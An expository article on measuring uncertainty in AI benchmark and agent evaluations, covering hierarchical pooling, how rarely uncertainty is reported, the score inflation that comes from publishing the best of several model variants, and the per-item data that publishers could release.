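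Testing every model in all six harnesses and averaging would reduce the harness contribution to a lead from 5 points to about 2. Many neighbouring models would still score too close together to separate. A buyer who has already chosen a harness should ignore the harness contribution and compare the models in that harness, with an interval that covers new tasks.

### Pooling small samples

Agent evaluations often have many categories with few tasks in each, partly because a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software for such data, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. It fits hierarchical models with levels for items, benchmarks, subject areas and AI models. As in the mouse trials, the hierarchical models pull noisy estimates toward the group average (partial pooling).

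Suppose a model's true accuracy varies across 20 categories with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 points, and each category has 10 items. Sampling error has a standard deviation of about 15 points, so real differences account for only 29% of the variance in the measured scores. If a category scored 90%, pooling would give 69% as the best estimate of its true accuracy. Across all the categories, pooling would cut the typical error from about 15 points to 8. With 1,000 items per category, the estimate would be 89%, so pooling would make little difference.

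The published examples are consistent with this. When Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 items, the hierarchical model found much the same differences as ordinary t-tests. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary reports the same and puts more emphasis on using the framework for small samples and agents. On most of the 165 tasks in the GAIA benchmark, agents either succeeded in all ten attempts or failed in all ten, so the beta-binomial model described earlier fitted better than the binomial one.

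Pooling depends on the categories being exchangeable. If one category needs a tool that the agent lacks, moving its score toward the others makes the estimate worse. Pooling also needs enough categories. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, about 1.8 apart in log-odds, but the prior for the standard deviation between subject areas had a scale of only 0.1. Data from two areas cannot fully correct a prior this narrow, so the overall estimate would be a poor basis for forecasting a third area.

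Luettgau and colleagues also recommend concluding that two models perform equally well if one's interval lies inside the other's. This is a mistake, because almost any two models would count as equivalent if the test were small enough. For example, a model that solves 12 of 20 items has an interval from about 39% to 78%. Another model with an interval of 70% to 74% would count as its equal, even though the true gap could be 30 points.

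*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes evalstats, a software package that is more cautious with small tests. It chooses a method based on the type and amount of data, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. For fewer than 100 items, it warns against using the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed items.

### What publishers report in late 2026

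Few papers on benchmarks report uncertainty. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences and found that statistical tests were rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that 16% of benchmark articles published between 2018 and 2024 included either uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Reporting uncertainty is more common in graph machine learning, which deals with data about networks. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that the share of papers in that field reporting standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has not risen since.

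Reports on new models seldom include the comparisons needed to show what caused a result. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used language models to code a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only 4 stated that the developers had done more than one training run, and only 8 included competing models rerun under a common setup. The reports made 73 claims about new designs or training methods. For 20 of these claims, the supporting comparison also changed something else, and for 34 there was no comparison.

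*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* says that most agent papers report a single run per task. Large developers now usually report more. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 averages most scores over five trials. The card takes competitors' scores from their own publications, so comparisons with them vary the setup as well as the model. Published settings can also be wrong. Two days after publication, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) corrected the reasoning effort level that had given Fable 5 its best result on one benchmark.

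Some developers also publish standard errors. Vellum, a software company, reports that Anthropic gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for Terminal-Bench-Science. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% on this benchmark and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, a gap of more than four standard errors even at the upper figure. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% on the benchmark's public leaderboard and 29.0% in Anthropic's own tests. This is a small external replication, but one model is not enough to estimate how often the leaderboard and Anthropic's tests would agree.

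Published intervals differ in which sources of variation they cover. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found that Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval account for the choice of items, MLE-bench and PaperBench account only for repeated runs, and SWE-bench gives no interval. None of the ten separated the variance due to prompts, temperature or interactions. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI resampled only the attempts at each problem and acknowledged that the resulting intervals could be too narrow.

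Leaderboards have similar gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, as updated in November 2026, averages scores from three benchmarks with a total of 322 tasks and three attempts at each. It documents the judges and the rules for failed attempts in detail but describes no confidence interval. If an agent scored 50% on every benchmark, and half the variance in its results came from differences between tasks and half from differences between runs, the index would have a standard error of about 2.4 points as an estimate of performance on similar tasks. About half of that error variance would come from Terminal-Bench, which has only 66 tasks but counts for a third of the index. The index has also gone through eight versions since May, so a month-to-month change in an agent's score may reflect new tasks or judges.

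### Publishing the best of several attempts

All these calculations assume that the publisher did not choose which result to release. Suppose a developer tests K equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. If their errors are independent and normally distributed,

expected inflation = σ × expected maximum of K standard normal draws

where σ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. With the 1.5-point standard deviation found for agents on SWE-bench Verified, publishing the best of five runs would add about 1.7 points to the score, and the best of ten would add 2.3.

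Messing applies the formula to a documented case. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that 27 private variants of Meta's Llama 4 were on Chatbot Arena before the model's launch, and that only the top scorer's result became public. The site uses Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of matches. Messing resampled 4,676 matches to estimate how much a developer could gain from 27 attempts under different scoring methods. The first column of figures uses those matches, with a median of 163 per model. The second projects the result to the number of votes a model typically has at launch.

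| Scoring method | Expected gain, 4,676 matches (Elo) | Expected gain, 3,464 votes per model (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge model, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judge models, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

The middle row falls least because more votes cannot average out the peculiarities of a single judge and prompt.

If the variants differ in quality, these figures are upper limits, because part of the highest scorer's lead then reflects real quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of τ, the inflation is σ²/√(σ² + τ²) times the expected maximum. When τ equals σ, this is 71% of the figure for variants of equal quality. Errors that all the variants share do not affect which one scores highest, so they do not inflate its score.

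Researchers who use language models to label data can also select among results. Messing cites a study by Baumann and colleagues in which changing the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects. Someone who reads only the chosen result cannot tell how many others there were. A developer choosing a variant can avoid the bias by evaluating the chosen variant again and publishing the second score, whatever it is.

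### A minimum record

Arawjo's software needs only a spreadsheet with one row for each item, condition and score, plus a column for the run if there was more than one. A few more columns would allow most of the analyses in the preceding sections.

| Column | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Item label | Separating between-item variance; comparing models item by item |
| Run number and time | Estimating run-to-run variance; detecting drift |
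| Model version and settings | Identifying which results are replicates of one another |
| Prompt, harness, judge, host and resource limits | Estimating the effects of conditions that varied; listing those that did not |
| Score and how the attempt ended | Finding known causes such as time limits, refusals and machine errors |
| Exclusion or rerun, with the reason | Checking for selection |

The publisher should also state how many variants it tried. Much of this information is missing even from papers that introduce benchmarks. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), a pilot audit by one person, often found no record of the harness, model settings, costs or types of failure in the papers it covered.

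Wang asks leaderboards to release question-level results, preferably with several answers per question, so that everyone who uses the benchmark can share one analysis of the noise. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks for each task's variance across runs, and the Princeton researchers use five runs per task. To measure an interaction, the publisher also has to test at least two models under at least two prompts, harnesses or hosts, and run each combination at least twice.

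Existing releases do not always include repeated runs of every system under every condition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page provides 5,785 item-level responses from seven systems under ten conditions, equivalent to 65 passes over the 89 tasks. Running every system twice under every condition would take 140 passes.

The file would be small, with 10,000 rows for two models, 500 items, two harnesses and five runs. Publishers who keep their questions secret to stop models from training on them can replace each question with an arbitrary label, since the variance calculations require only a record of which answers belong to the same item.
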